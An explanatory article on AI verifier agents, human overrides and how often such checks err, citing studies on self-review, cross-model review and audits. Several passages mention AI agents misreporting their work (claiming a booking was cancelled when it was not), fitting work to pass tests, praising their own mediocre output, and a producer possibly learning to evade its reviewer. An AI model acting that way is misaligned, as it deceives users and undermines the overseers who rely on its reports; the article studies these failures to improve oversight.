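# Verifier agents and human override in the oversight of AI-produced work

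## What producers, verifiers, verdicts and overrides are

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and uses tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Agents write software, draft reports, extract data from documents and attempt mathematical proofs. People who rely on this work need a way to tell whether it is correct. Often, a second agent or an ordinary program checks the first agent's work, and a person can overrule the check.

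The agent that makes the work is the *producer*, and each piece it hands over is a *work item*, such as a code change, a section of a report or an extracted record. The *verifier*, a separate agent or program, examines the item and returns a *verdict* of acceptance or rejection. If an item cannot proceed without passing the check, the check is a *gate*. An accepted item goes to its users or to the next stage of work, and a rejected one usually goes back to the producer for another attempt. Sometimes the verifier cannot decide. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns "unverified" when it cannot run the check that matters, as happened when a task called for an image-segmentation model that would not run in the verifier's sealed environment. Handing an item to a person, for this or any other reason, is *escalation*.

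That person, the *reviewer*, looks at the item together with the verdict and either lets the verdict stand or replaces it. Replacing it is an *override*, which can mean releasing an item that the verifier rejected or holding back one that it accepted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises the EU AI Act as requiring that human oversight include the ability to override, reverse or disregard a system's output. People override for many reasons. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts doctors' overrides of AI recommendations by cause, and lists lack of time and lack of skill alongside real disagreement.

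For the loop to work, a verifier's verdict must have some force. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) reserve the word "verification" for binding checks by a component other than the one that made the work, so the producer cannot treat a rejection as advice and carry on. They also want a limit on rejections, after which the system stops and reports where it failed. These rules bind the producer but not the reviewer.

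The loop exists mainly because agents now produce more than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked one software company until April 2026. By then, the monthly number of proposed code changes had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and the share reviewed by at least one person had fallen from 89% to 68%. The company was unusually keen on AI, so the shift elsewhere may be smaller. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) predicts that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

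### What a check can establish

Suppose a user asks a producer for a table of a company's revenue over five years, in euros, with one row per year. A check might test whether the table meets the written specification, with five rows and amounts in euros. It might test whether the table is factually correct, with amounts that match the company's accounts. Or it might test whether the table is what the user wanted. She may have needed revenue without a subsidiary that the company has since sold, and not thought to write that down. A table can pass any one of these checks and fail the other two.

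Specifications are the easiest of the three to check by program, which is why GitLab, a maker of software-development tools, advises teams to define acceptance criteria before an agent starts work. But the tests that stand in for a specification are usually narrower than the specification itself. Afoud and Wu point out that a fixed rule passes anything that is wrong in a way the rule does not cover. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a benchmark task required a fast routine for finding the dominant eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector, and gave the equation that the two must satisfy. The official correctness tests used a single random matrix of each size, and the producer's routine earned full marks. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the equation fails. That matrix combines entries of around 10²³ with entries smaller than one. Many users would never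 need such an input, so the failure may not conflict with their wishes, but the routine still violates the written specification.

Checking facts requires evidence from outside the producer's account. An agent handling a customer's request can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, and only the database shows whether the booking was cancelled. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain why its verifiers give the recorded state of a system precedence over the dialogue. Because a date of birth appeared somewhere in the conversation, one verifier written without that rule accepted a run in which the agent had never checked the customer's identity.

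What the user wanted is harder to establish, because much of it is never written down. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, asked maintainers of open-source projects whether they would merge AI-written code changes that had passed automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency (they approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged). Some of the rejected changes had faults that the tests missed, such as not fixing the problem or breaking other code. Others worked but were not what the maintainers wanted, because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the proportion is weak evidence about newer agents. Verifiers can also object to work that does what the user wanted.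 According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), many of the "issues" that an automated code reviewer might raise are false alarms or come from misreading what the user intended.

A person has the final say about what she wanted. If the user of the revenue table says that the subsidiary should be left out, no evidence can prove her mistaken, although she may change her mind later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that users' criteria for a correct result are subjective and change. However, the number of rows in the table and the amounts in the accounts do not depend on anyone's opinion, and a reviewer can be wrong about both. Participants in the same research missed small errors that had large effects.

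An override therefore carries a different weight depending on what it is about. If the person who requested the work says "This is not what I asked for," that settles the matter. But "This amount is wrong" is a claim that needs checking, just as the verifier's verdict does. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) likewise treats human oversight as a verification stage whose reliability has to be established. A reviewer who is not the user is in a weaker position even when judging what the user wanted, because he has to guess.

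### False acceptance and false rejection

The *ground truth* is whether an item is in fact right, whatever anyone has said about it. A verdict can be wrong in two ways: a *false acceptance*, in which the verifier accepts an item that is wrong, and a *false rejection*, in which it rejects an item that is right. Passing the faulty eigenvalue routine in the benchmark tests was a false acceptance. Sun and colleagues report that the verifier that caught this fault made false rejections on two other tasks. In each, it rejected the only successful attempt out of five because it had read one clause of the instructions too literally.

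The balance between false acceptances and false rejections differs a great deal from one verifier to another. An extreme case appears in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), where two AI verifiers judged dossiers of evidence from computer-network tasks. Six dossiers were clean, and another 24 each contained one planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary passed off as raw device output. Both verifiers accepted all 30, so each made 24 false acceptances and no false rejections. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24 defective dossiers, but the researchers had written it for exactly those four kinds of defect, and it would not have caught other kinds.

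Zhang and colleagues observed the reverse tendency in verifiers that AI agents write for themselves. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the verifiers from their own system accepted only 45% of the known-correct reference solutions. The official, largely hand-written verifiers more often erred by accepting wrong work. One likely cause of excess strictness is that agents add checks for details the task leaves open, and each extra check can reject a correct solution.

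To count either error, people need to know which items are right. In practice they rely on a *reference label*, a recorded answer that stands in for the ground truth and can itself be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, came from a screening in which 93 developers discarded more than two thirds of the original tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong code a year later.

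### A worked example

The effects of the two errors are easier to see in an invented example, where the ground truth is known. Suppose a producer makes 1,000 items, of which 200 are wrong. The verifier accepts 30% of the wrong items and rejects 10% of the right ones.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right items | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong items | 60 | 140 | 200 |
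| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 accepted items, 60 (7.7%) are wrong, and of the 220 rejected items, 80 (36%) are right. These percentages are easy to confuse with the verifier's error rates. The false acceptance rate, 30%, is the share of wrong items that the verifier accepts. Somebody about to use an accepted item needs to know the share of accepted items that are wrong, which is 7.7%.

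An acceptance in this example is fairly reliable and a rejection is much less so. The producer is right four times out of five, so right items outnumber wrong ones by 4 to 1 before the check. The verifier accepts 90% of right items and 30% of wrong ones, so an acceptance triples the odds that an item is right, to 12 to 1. It rejects 70% of wrong items and 10% of right ones, so a rejection multiplies the odds that an item is wrong by seven, from 1 to 4 up to 7 to 4. A rejection is stronger evidence than an acceptance, but it leaves more doubt because most items are right to begin with.

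A false rejection is also more likely to be noticed than a false acceptance, because a rejected item goes back to the producer or up to a reviewer, who has a reason to look at it again. This makes extra work, and the producer may spoil a good item while trying to repair it. Nobody has a similar reason to recheck an accepted item. The 60 wrong items go out with 720 right ones, so a reviewer who read accepted items at random would read about 13 for each wrong one they found.

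Both percentages depend on the producer as much as on the verifier. Write *e* for the share of the producer's items that are wrong, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. Then

- share of accepted items that are wrong = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*))
- share of rejected items that are right = (1 − *e*)*r* / ((1 − *e*)*r* + *e*(1 − *a*))

With the verifier held at 30% and 10%, a change of producer gives these results:

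| Producer's error rate | Accepted items that are wrong | Rejected items that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 56% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 36% |
| 40% | 18% | 18% |

As the producer improves, the verifier's acceptances become more trustworthy and its rejections less so. Once fewer than 12.5% of items are wrong, most rejections fall on good work, and a reviewer who sees only the rejections might conclude that the verifier has got worse when it has not changed. Accepting everything would also make fewer mistakes in total below that rate, but this is a poor reason to drop the verifier, because releasing one wrong item may do far more harm than several needless repairs. At an error rate of 10%, accepting everything would release 100 wrong items in every 1,000, compared with 30 when the verifier is used.

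Trębacz and colleagues set out this trade-off for automated code review. A reported bug is worth raising if the saving from catching a real bug, multiplied by the chance that the report is correct, exceeds the effort of checking the report plus the expected damage from a false alarm. In the example, a rejection has a 64% chance of being correct when the producer errs on a fifth of its items, but a 27% chance when it errs on a twentieth. The same rejection could therefore be worth a reviewer's time in the first case but not in the second.

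The second table assumes that the verifier's rates stay the same when the producer changes, but they may not. The code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues trained found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code generated by the same underlying model as the reviewer. As a producer improves, its obvious mistakes might also disappear first, leaving the ones that a verifier tends to miss. If the producer's error rate fell to 5% while the false acceptance rate rose from 30% to 60%, 3.4% of accepted items would be wrong, twice the figure in the table.

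## Separating the agent that checks from the agent that produces

A verifier is useful to the extent that it catches mistakes the producer missed. If both agents tend to make the same mistakes, wrong items pass the check, and acceptance is weak evidence that an item is correct. Designers can separate the two to varying degrees by giving the verifier a fresh *context* (the text a model works from, including its instructions and its own earlier output), running it on a different model, or letting it gather evidence that the producer did not supply.

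| Arrangement | What it removes | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent, same context | Nothing | Conversation, model and evidence |
| Same model, fresh context | The conversation that led to the work | Model and evidence |
| Different model | Faults peculiar to one model | Evidence, and faults common to many models |
| Check on new evidence | Reliance on the producer's account | The reading of the task, and anything the producer altered before the check |

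An arrangement lower in the table doesn't necessarily include the ones above it. For example, a second model that only rereads the code lacks the new evidence that an agent gets by testing its own code, even though that agent shares everything else with the producer.

### The same agent in the same context

The easiest check is to ask the producer to review its own work. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompted models improved their own answers this way on general tasks. Self-correction did work when models received reliable external feedback.

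Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, investigated whether models leave their errors alone because they cannot recognise them. Tsui planted the same error in two places. In one test it stood in the model's own answer (for example, "The answer is 3" in reply to a question about 1 + 1), and the model continued from there. In the other test, the identical words stood in the user's message. Tsui then computed

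blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without training in extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning the models recovered from an error in their own answer about a third as often as from the same error in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct errors they otherwise left uncorrected. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Typical fine-tuning examples for these models contain no self-corrections, whereas examples written by reasoning models contain dozens, so newer models may be less prone to it.

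A model often knows how to fix a planted error. Tsui also used errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When these errors came from an external source, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models probably could not recognise many of the rest in anyone's work, so a change of context would not help them catch those.

### The same model in a fresh context

A model that checks its work in a new session no longer sees the conversation in which it produced that work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the effect on 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors for the reviewing model to list. Song scored the lists by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Claude scored 27.1% in the session that had produced the work and 28.6%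 in a new one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions, but the statistical test behind it used only the first of three runs. The reviewer in the fresh session also did not see the user's original request, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the fresh session. Neither paper has been peer reviewed, and the safest reading is that a fresh context helps little or that its benefit is too small to detect with 30 items.

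A much larger experiment found that models often miss their own errors even when they check in a fresh context. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five datasets of questions about medical images. The models were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions and then, in a fresh context, was given the image, the question and its answer and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

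A lenient verifier would accept errors from any model, so Jin and colleagues also had all six models judge every wrong answer, without revealing which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgments. After adjustment for each verifier's general leniency and how easily each producer's errors passed, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of the others, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from another model, an odds ratio of 2.32 would raise that chance to 70% for an answer it had written itself, and 8.53 would raise it to about 90%.

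Part of this could be a general preference for one's own style. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models also favoured their own right answers, but on average the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. The figures varied widely between models, and Jin and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

One possible cause is that seeing the proposed answer may draw the verifier into agreement. Seeing it clearly has some effect, since one of the models, Phi-4, accepted both answers in 63 of 68 pairs of directly opposite yes-or-no answers to the same question. But hiding the answer did not solve the problem. When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they repeated that error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new attempts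 were right.

Jin and colleagues attribute this to the kind of problem involved. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Solving an equation may take many steps, for example, but anyone can test a proposed solution by substituting it back in. Checking an answer about an image is no easier, because the verifier has to repeat the producer's work. To decide whether a scan shows fluid in the left lung, it has to read the scan, and a model that misread it once will probably misread it again.

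### A different model

Since the six medical models accepted one another's errors less readily than their own, switching models should remove some shared mistakes. Song tested this by giving Claude's 30 pieces of work to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a review by Claude in a fresh session, but the two found partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

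This gain may have come from using a better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash offered no advantage over Claude, so a different but weaker model may add nothing. Even two fresh sessions of Claude shared only about 52% of their combined finds, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models, so much of what a second reviewer adds comes from reviewing the work twice.

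Models from different developers also share more errors than one might expect. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so using a different model as the checker may help less as models improve.

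### A check that draws on new evidence

A verifier can also look beyond the producer's account, for example by checking the database to see if a booking was really cancelled. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code than when it saw only the changed lines.

Extra information does not by itself make a verifier more accurate. Jin and colleagues gave five of their models 40 medical images, each with a marked region, and asked them to verify statements about whether the region's centre was left or right of the middle, or above or below it. The models were correct in 48% of cases without further help, and in 44% when the researchers supplied a true but irrelevant coordinate, such as the region's vertical position for a question about left and right. Accuracy rose to 57% when the researchers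 supplied the coordinate that settled the question, which is still poor for models that had effectively been given the answer.

Jin and colleagues propose a remedy, *MirageCheck*, designed to get such a decisive observation from the same model and image. It rechecks answers that the verifier has accepted, using a fresh context at every stage.

1. *Contrast.* The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer, which gives a rival answer. A second call, which sees both answers but not the image, turns their difference into a neutral question. If the original places a lesion in the left lung and the rival places it in the right, the question is which side the lesion is on.
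2. *Measure.* A new call sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer, and writes down what it observes.
3. *Bind.* A further call sees this observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which is the original, and picks the one that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if it picks the original.

The rival answer only determines what to look for and does not count as a vote against the original. This limit matters because the rival comes from the same fallible model. When the observing call could see both answers, false acceptances rose by 3 percentage points.

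With the full procedure, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 71.0% to between 40% and 45%, depending on which of the paper's tables one averages. Part of the drop came from rejecting more answers overall, including right ones. On one dataset, false acceptances fell from 72% to 40% while false rejections rose from 15% to 31%. Rejecting the same number of accepted answers at random would have lowered false acceptances only to 66%, so most of the improvement on that dataset came from better separating right answers from wrong ones. Still, if right and wrong answers were equally common, the verdicts would be correct only about 60% of the time. Each item also takes about nine calls to the model.

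Evidence that seems new can also be the producer's own work in another form. In a database-recovery task that Sun and colleagues describe, the verifier inspected the actual files, as it should, but judged the contents against the database that the producer had repaired. It accepted a wrong result, and so did a stronger model in the same role.

### Choices in designing a verifier

A producer that sets the criteria after finishing its work can fit them to what it made, for instance by reducing the task to passing the tests that came with it. Setting the criteria beforehand prevents this and gives the producer a clear target. But if the producer and the verifier work from the same criteria, neither will account for a requirement that the criteria omit.

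Designers must also decide how much the verifier sees. Withholding the producer's reasoning keeps the verifier from following the same argument to the same mistake. Withholding the user's request is riskier, because the verifier then cannot tell whether the work does what the user asked. When Song withheld the request, F1 rose by 2 to 3 points for the two Gemini models and was practically unchanged for GPT-5.4, but Song did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. The planted errors were faults in the work itself, and a reviewer could find many of them without the request, so this experiment probably understates the harm of withholding it.

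The verifier's tools matter too, since a model with only a transcript cannot inspect the finished files.

Finally, the verifier can return a score, a critique or evidence. Scores make it easy to rank several attempts, but the scores may be nearly identical. Sun and colleagues had a model score 180 attempts at command-line tasks between 0 and 1, and 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so a difference of a few hundredths often decided which attempt was chosen as the best. A critique gives the producer something to repair, but nobody can tell from the critique alone whether it is right. Evidence, such as an input that makes a program fail, lets a reviewer repeat the check without trusting the verifier's judgement.

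### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a system that builds complete web applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. Its engineer had noticed that agents praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. A second agent assigned to grade the work was still lenient, but making it sceptical proved far easier than making the producer critical of itself.

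A *planner* first expands the prompt into a product specification. It leaves out most technical detail because a mistake there would carry over into all later work. The *generator* (the producer) then works in sprints, building one feature in each. Before writing any code for a sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to test it. The *evaluator* (the verifier) reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. The resulting contract can be very detailed, as in one sprint of a program for making video games, which had 27 criteria for the level editor.

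Once the generator has built the feature, the evaluator operates the running application through Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. It clicks through the pages as a user would and checks the database. It then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below the threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives detailed feedback on what went wrong.

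Anthropic compared this system with a single agent on the request for a game maker. In the single agent's version, the characters did not respond to the player. The full system's version was playable but cost more than 20 times as much. This is weak evidence for the evaluator in particular, because it rests on one request, the engineer who built the system judged the result, and the planner also contributed.

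Early versions of the evaluator found real problems but rated them unimportant and approved the work. They also tested superficially. The engineer read the logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the evaluator's instructions, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. The evaluator still missed bugs in less accessible features.

The evaluator's value also depended on how capable the generator was. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the generator could do more tasks reliably without help, and for those tasks the evaluator was an unnecessary expense. On harder work it still found important gaps, such as a record button in a music program that captured no sound. The evaluator was less help with the music itself, because Claude cannot hear.

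### VeriMAP's planner, executor, verifier and coordinator

In Anthropic's system, the producer helps write the criteria for its own work. In VeriMAP, the system presented in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a planner writes all the criteria. The planner divides a task into subtasks and records which ones depend on the results of others. For each subtask, it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and writes *verification functions*. Some of these are short Python programs that test the output, and others are criteria in ordinary language for a model to apply.

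An *executor*, the producer in this design, carries out one subtask. It receives the instruction and the results of earlier subtasks but not the overall task, so a smaller, cheaper model can do the work. The *verifier* then applies all the functions, and the subtask fails if any of them fails. A *coordinator* sends a failed subtask back with the error message or explanation, allowing three attempts by default. If all the attempts fail, the coordinator gives the record to the planner, which writes a new plan, and work restarts from the beginning. After five rounds of planning, the system stops and reports failure.

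In one problem from the experiments, a function written by VeriMAP's planner caught an error that a verifier with only general instructions missed. The task was to find a number *x* that never solves the equation (1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0, whatever the value of *a*. Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, and the executor gave both as the answer. The verifier accepted them because both make the denominator zero. The planner's function put each value back into the original equation. At *x* = 2 the left side equals 16 for every *a*, so 2 is never a solution. At *x* = −2 it is always 0, so −2 is always a solution. The function rejected the answer, and the executor corrected it on the next attempt.

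Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a similar system whose verifier had no planned functions. Both used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the executor. VeriMAP solved 41.2% of a set of mathematics olympiad problems, against 29.0% for the other system, and 40.5% of a set of hard programming tasks, against 28.4%. The two were almost equal on questions that required searching a collection of articles, where most of the functions were written in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 working alone with tools solved 40.8% of the olympiad problems, so VeriMAP's main benefit on those problems was that a cheaper model could do most of the work.

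The planned functions also made the verifier stricter. On the hard programming tasks, the generic verifier passed incorrect work in 71.6% of cases and never failed correct work. VeriMAP passed incorrect work in 23.0% and failed correct work in 21.6%. These percentages appear to be shares of all tasks, so they are not error rates as defined in the worked example. A weak planner would harm both production and checking, since it writes the executor's instructions as well as the tests.

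### Agent-as-a-Verifier and its certificates

Sun and colleagues also divide up the verifier's own work. In Agent-as-a-Verifier, six model roles that share no conversation propose checks, run them and review the results. An ordinary program then computes the verdict by fixed rules, so no model can pass an item by itself.

After a producer finishes, an *extractor* breaks its account into separate claims before any check has run, so the results cannot influence what the system decides to test. A *compiler* writes the conditions for accepting the final outcome. It sees the task and a description of the starting state but not the producer's account or files, so it cannot adopt a narrower goal that the producer may have set itself. A *critic* then looks for cases in which wrong work would meet every condition, which would mean that a condition is missing, and cases in which correct work would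 fail a condition, which would mean that the condition is too strict.

For each condition that survives, an *oracle* proposes a way to check it, an *executor* (here a part of the verifier) runs the check, and a *judger* reviews whether the check was adequate and faithfully carried out. The producer's log of its actions cannot settle a condition about the finished files. A rejection requires conclusive evidence, and a crashed or incomplete check does not count as evidence. The program combines the results into one of five verdicts: verified, supported (when some of the evidence has limits), partial, unverified or refuted. It returns the verdict in a *certificate* with the claims, checks and evidence, so that a reviewer can inspect them and rerun the checks.

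Sun and colleagues compared certificates with scores on 36 command-line tasks, each with five recorded attempts, some right and some wrong. Choosing by certificate led to a right attempt on 30 tasks, while choosing by score with the same underlying model did so on 24. The figure of 30 is slightly inflated because certificates could tie for first place, and a task counted as a success if any of the tied attempts was right.

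The system can also work alongside a producer agent and report failed checks to the producer before it finishes. With this help, the same agent solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, 45 of 50 cybersecurity tasks instead of 37, and 11 of 12 mathematics problems instead of 8. But the assisted runs took about ten times as long, and on two of the three sets the system sent the agent back to work when it tried to stop without a certificate. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra effort. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per arrangement and did not compare the assisted agent with an unaided one that had the same computing budget.

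### A code reviewer that shares the author's model

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both writes and reviews code. The reviewer is specially trained to review but shares its underlying model with the writer. Trębacz and colleagues argue that reviewing is the easier task, since writing a correct change may require a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong often takes only a few well-chosen checks.

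By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change within the company. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Authors altered the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

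These figures show that people find the comments useful, but not how many bugs the reviewer misses. Changing the code in response to a comment also does not prove that the comment was right. Trębacz said in a talk about the project that even experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She once dismissed a comment on her own code and took an hour to discover that it was correct.

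The risk in sharing a model, according to the same talk, is that Codex might come to write code in ways that its reviewer does not flag. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing the reviewer's comments on Codex's code with those on human code, and they consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. Shared blind spots would produce a gap in the same direction as the one between 46% and 53%, but the two kinds of code also differ in other ways, so the gap is not enough to show whether the blind spots exist.

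Codex's reviewer and the medical verifiers both check work from their own model, with very different results. The 71.0% figure comes from small open models that could examine only an image, so it is a poor guide to how often a large model that can read and run a codebase would accept its own errors. Using a separate verifier reliably lets designers make the checking agent sceptical without changing the producer. A fresh context may also help the verifier notice an error it could already recognise. To catch an error that the producer could not have recognised, the verifier needs either knowledge that the producer's model lacks or an observation that can contradict the work.

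## Measuring how often a verifier is wrong

The worked example used assumed error rates of 30% for false acceptance and 10% for false rejection. For a real verifier, somebody has to estimate these rates by comparing its verdicts with the judgement of people who examined the same items. The estimate depends heavily on which items they examine and what they count as an error.

### The procedure

The testers first choose which items to check, and the safest choice is an *audit sample*, a random selection of the producer's work made without regard to the verdicts. Reviewing only the rejected items would miss every false acceptance, the more dangerous error, though it saves effort because somebody has to look at those items anyway.

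Each item then needs a reference label based on the same definition of error that the verifier is told to use. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, altered one fact in the source passages for each of 300 questions. Three models answered from the altered passages, and the same three then checked the answers against the originals. The reference label counted an answer as wrong only if it repeated the altered fact, but the verifiers had instructions to flag any factual error. One verifier flagged an answer that linked a lease-accounting rule to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, when the source credited a different body. This counted as a false alarm because the answer did not repeat the altered fact. A person examined 25 such apparent false alarms and found that 22 were real errors of another kind, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear.

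Labellers should not see the verifier's verdicts. Someone who knows the verifier accepted an item may read it less carefully, and the test would then partly measure the verifier's influence on the labeller. It also helps to have two people label each item separately and to settle disagreements by *adjudication*, a further judgement preferably made without seeing the earlier ones. If the labellers often disagree, the labels may be unreliable.

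The next step is to count false acceptances as a share of the wrong items and false rejections as a share of the right ones. A single accuracy figure is not enough, since a verifier that accepted everything in the worked example would be correct 80% of the time without catching any errors. The share of accepted items that are wrong can also mislead if the test set has a different proportion of wrong items than the producer's normal output. On a test set of 100 wrong and 100 right items, the example's verifier would accept 30 of the wrong items and 90 of the right ones, so 25% of its acceptances would be wrong, compared with 7.7% on normal output. If the verifier sometimes returns no verdict, those items need a separate count.

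Finally, the testers state the uncertainty. Suppose they draw 100 items at random from the example. About 20 will be wrong, and if the verifier accepted six of those, the 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate runs from about 15% to 52%. The false rejection rate is estimated from the 80 right items, so its interval is narrower, from 5% to 19%. Labelling 1,000 items would narrow the first interval to between 24% and 37%. Even if a test of *n* items finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 12% for the 25 apparent false alarms that Selvam and Ghosh examined.

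### Why the errors should be the producer's own

A verifier can do well on planted errors, as the rule-based checker did on the network dossiers, and still do badly on the errors its producer makes. Tests with planted errors can also miss a weakness that the producer and verifier share. Selvam and Ghosh found that their models detected the altered facts about equally well whether they or another model had written the answer. The difference was half a percentage point (confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7). The medical verifiers that Jin and colleagues tested, by contrast, were more lenient towards their own errors. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the origin of the errors probably explains part of the difference in results. Selvam and Ghosh's errors came from altered passages, not from the models' own misreading, and the verifier could compare each answer with the original passages.

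Collecting natural errors takes a lot of labeling, however. If a producer errs on 5% of its items, people must label about 2,000 items to find 100 wrong ones. Planting errors in good work takes much less work because the testers already know where the errors are.

### Planted errors and clean copies

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three altered ones, each with up to four errors: one each in a citation, a number, the mathematics and the paper's general consistency. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a citation error that slightly shifted a quoted value, to blatant, such as one that reversed the cited paper's conclusion.

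Twelve AI reviewers read the copies. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5 with two prompts and for Skepthical, the researchers' own system. Skepthical combines models from three companies, programs that check numbers and equations, and a step that reads the cited papers.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False share of flags, astrophysics | False share of flags, machine learning |
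|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

Other reviewers did far worse. With the one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 12% of the errors in astrophysics and 11% in machine learning, and two small open models that their developers had trained for reviewing found less than 3%.

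The last two columns give the share of flags on clean copies that adjudicators judged clearly false, not the share of clean papers that a gate would reject. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and adjudicators judged only three of them clearly false. A journal that rejected every flagged paper might still reject most of the clean copies. Many of the flags could be correct, because a preprint without planted errors can contain errors of its own.

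This measure can also worsen when the number of false flags falls. On the machine-learning papers, detailed instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the share of flags that were false rose.

A verifier with a low overall error rate may still be unreliable in one category. When the stronger systems flagged mathematical errors, adjudicators judged 30% of the flags false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general consistency. Language models planted the errors and did most of the adjudication, and the researchers checked the detection results against a human annotator for only one paper.

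### A blinded human audit

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked their verifier against human judgement in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*. In their tasks, an agent sees sample inputs and outputs from scientific software and writes a program to reproduce its behaviour. The verifier, an ordinary program, runs the agent's program on hidden inputs and compares the results with those of the original software. It allows small numerical differences and different ways of writing the same result.

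The researchers first built 35,873 test cases, some with correct outputs and others with deliberate errors. They used these cases to set the verifier's tolerances, so although it then judged every case correctly, this result is weak evidence of its accuracy on new work. They had also found that an earlier set of errors was so easy to spot that it could make the verifier look more reliable than it was.

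They then froze the verifier and tested it on 1,200 cases from 100 tasks set aside for the audit. It accepted three of the 800 cases labelled wrong and rejected six of the 400 labelled right. All six false rejections were among the 24 correct cases involving three-dimensional shapes. The false rejection rate was therefore 1.5% overall but 25% for three-dimensional shapes.

For the human audit, two annotators examined 200 of these cases blind and agreed on 96% of them. After adjudication, 100 cases counted as right and 100 as wrong. The verifier had accepted two of the wrong cases and rejected two of the right ones, so each error rate was 2% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6% to 7%). Four of the original 200 labels also differed from the adjudicated judgements, which shows that for a verifier this accurate, label errors can be as common as the verifier errors the test is meant to count.

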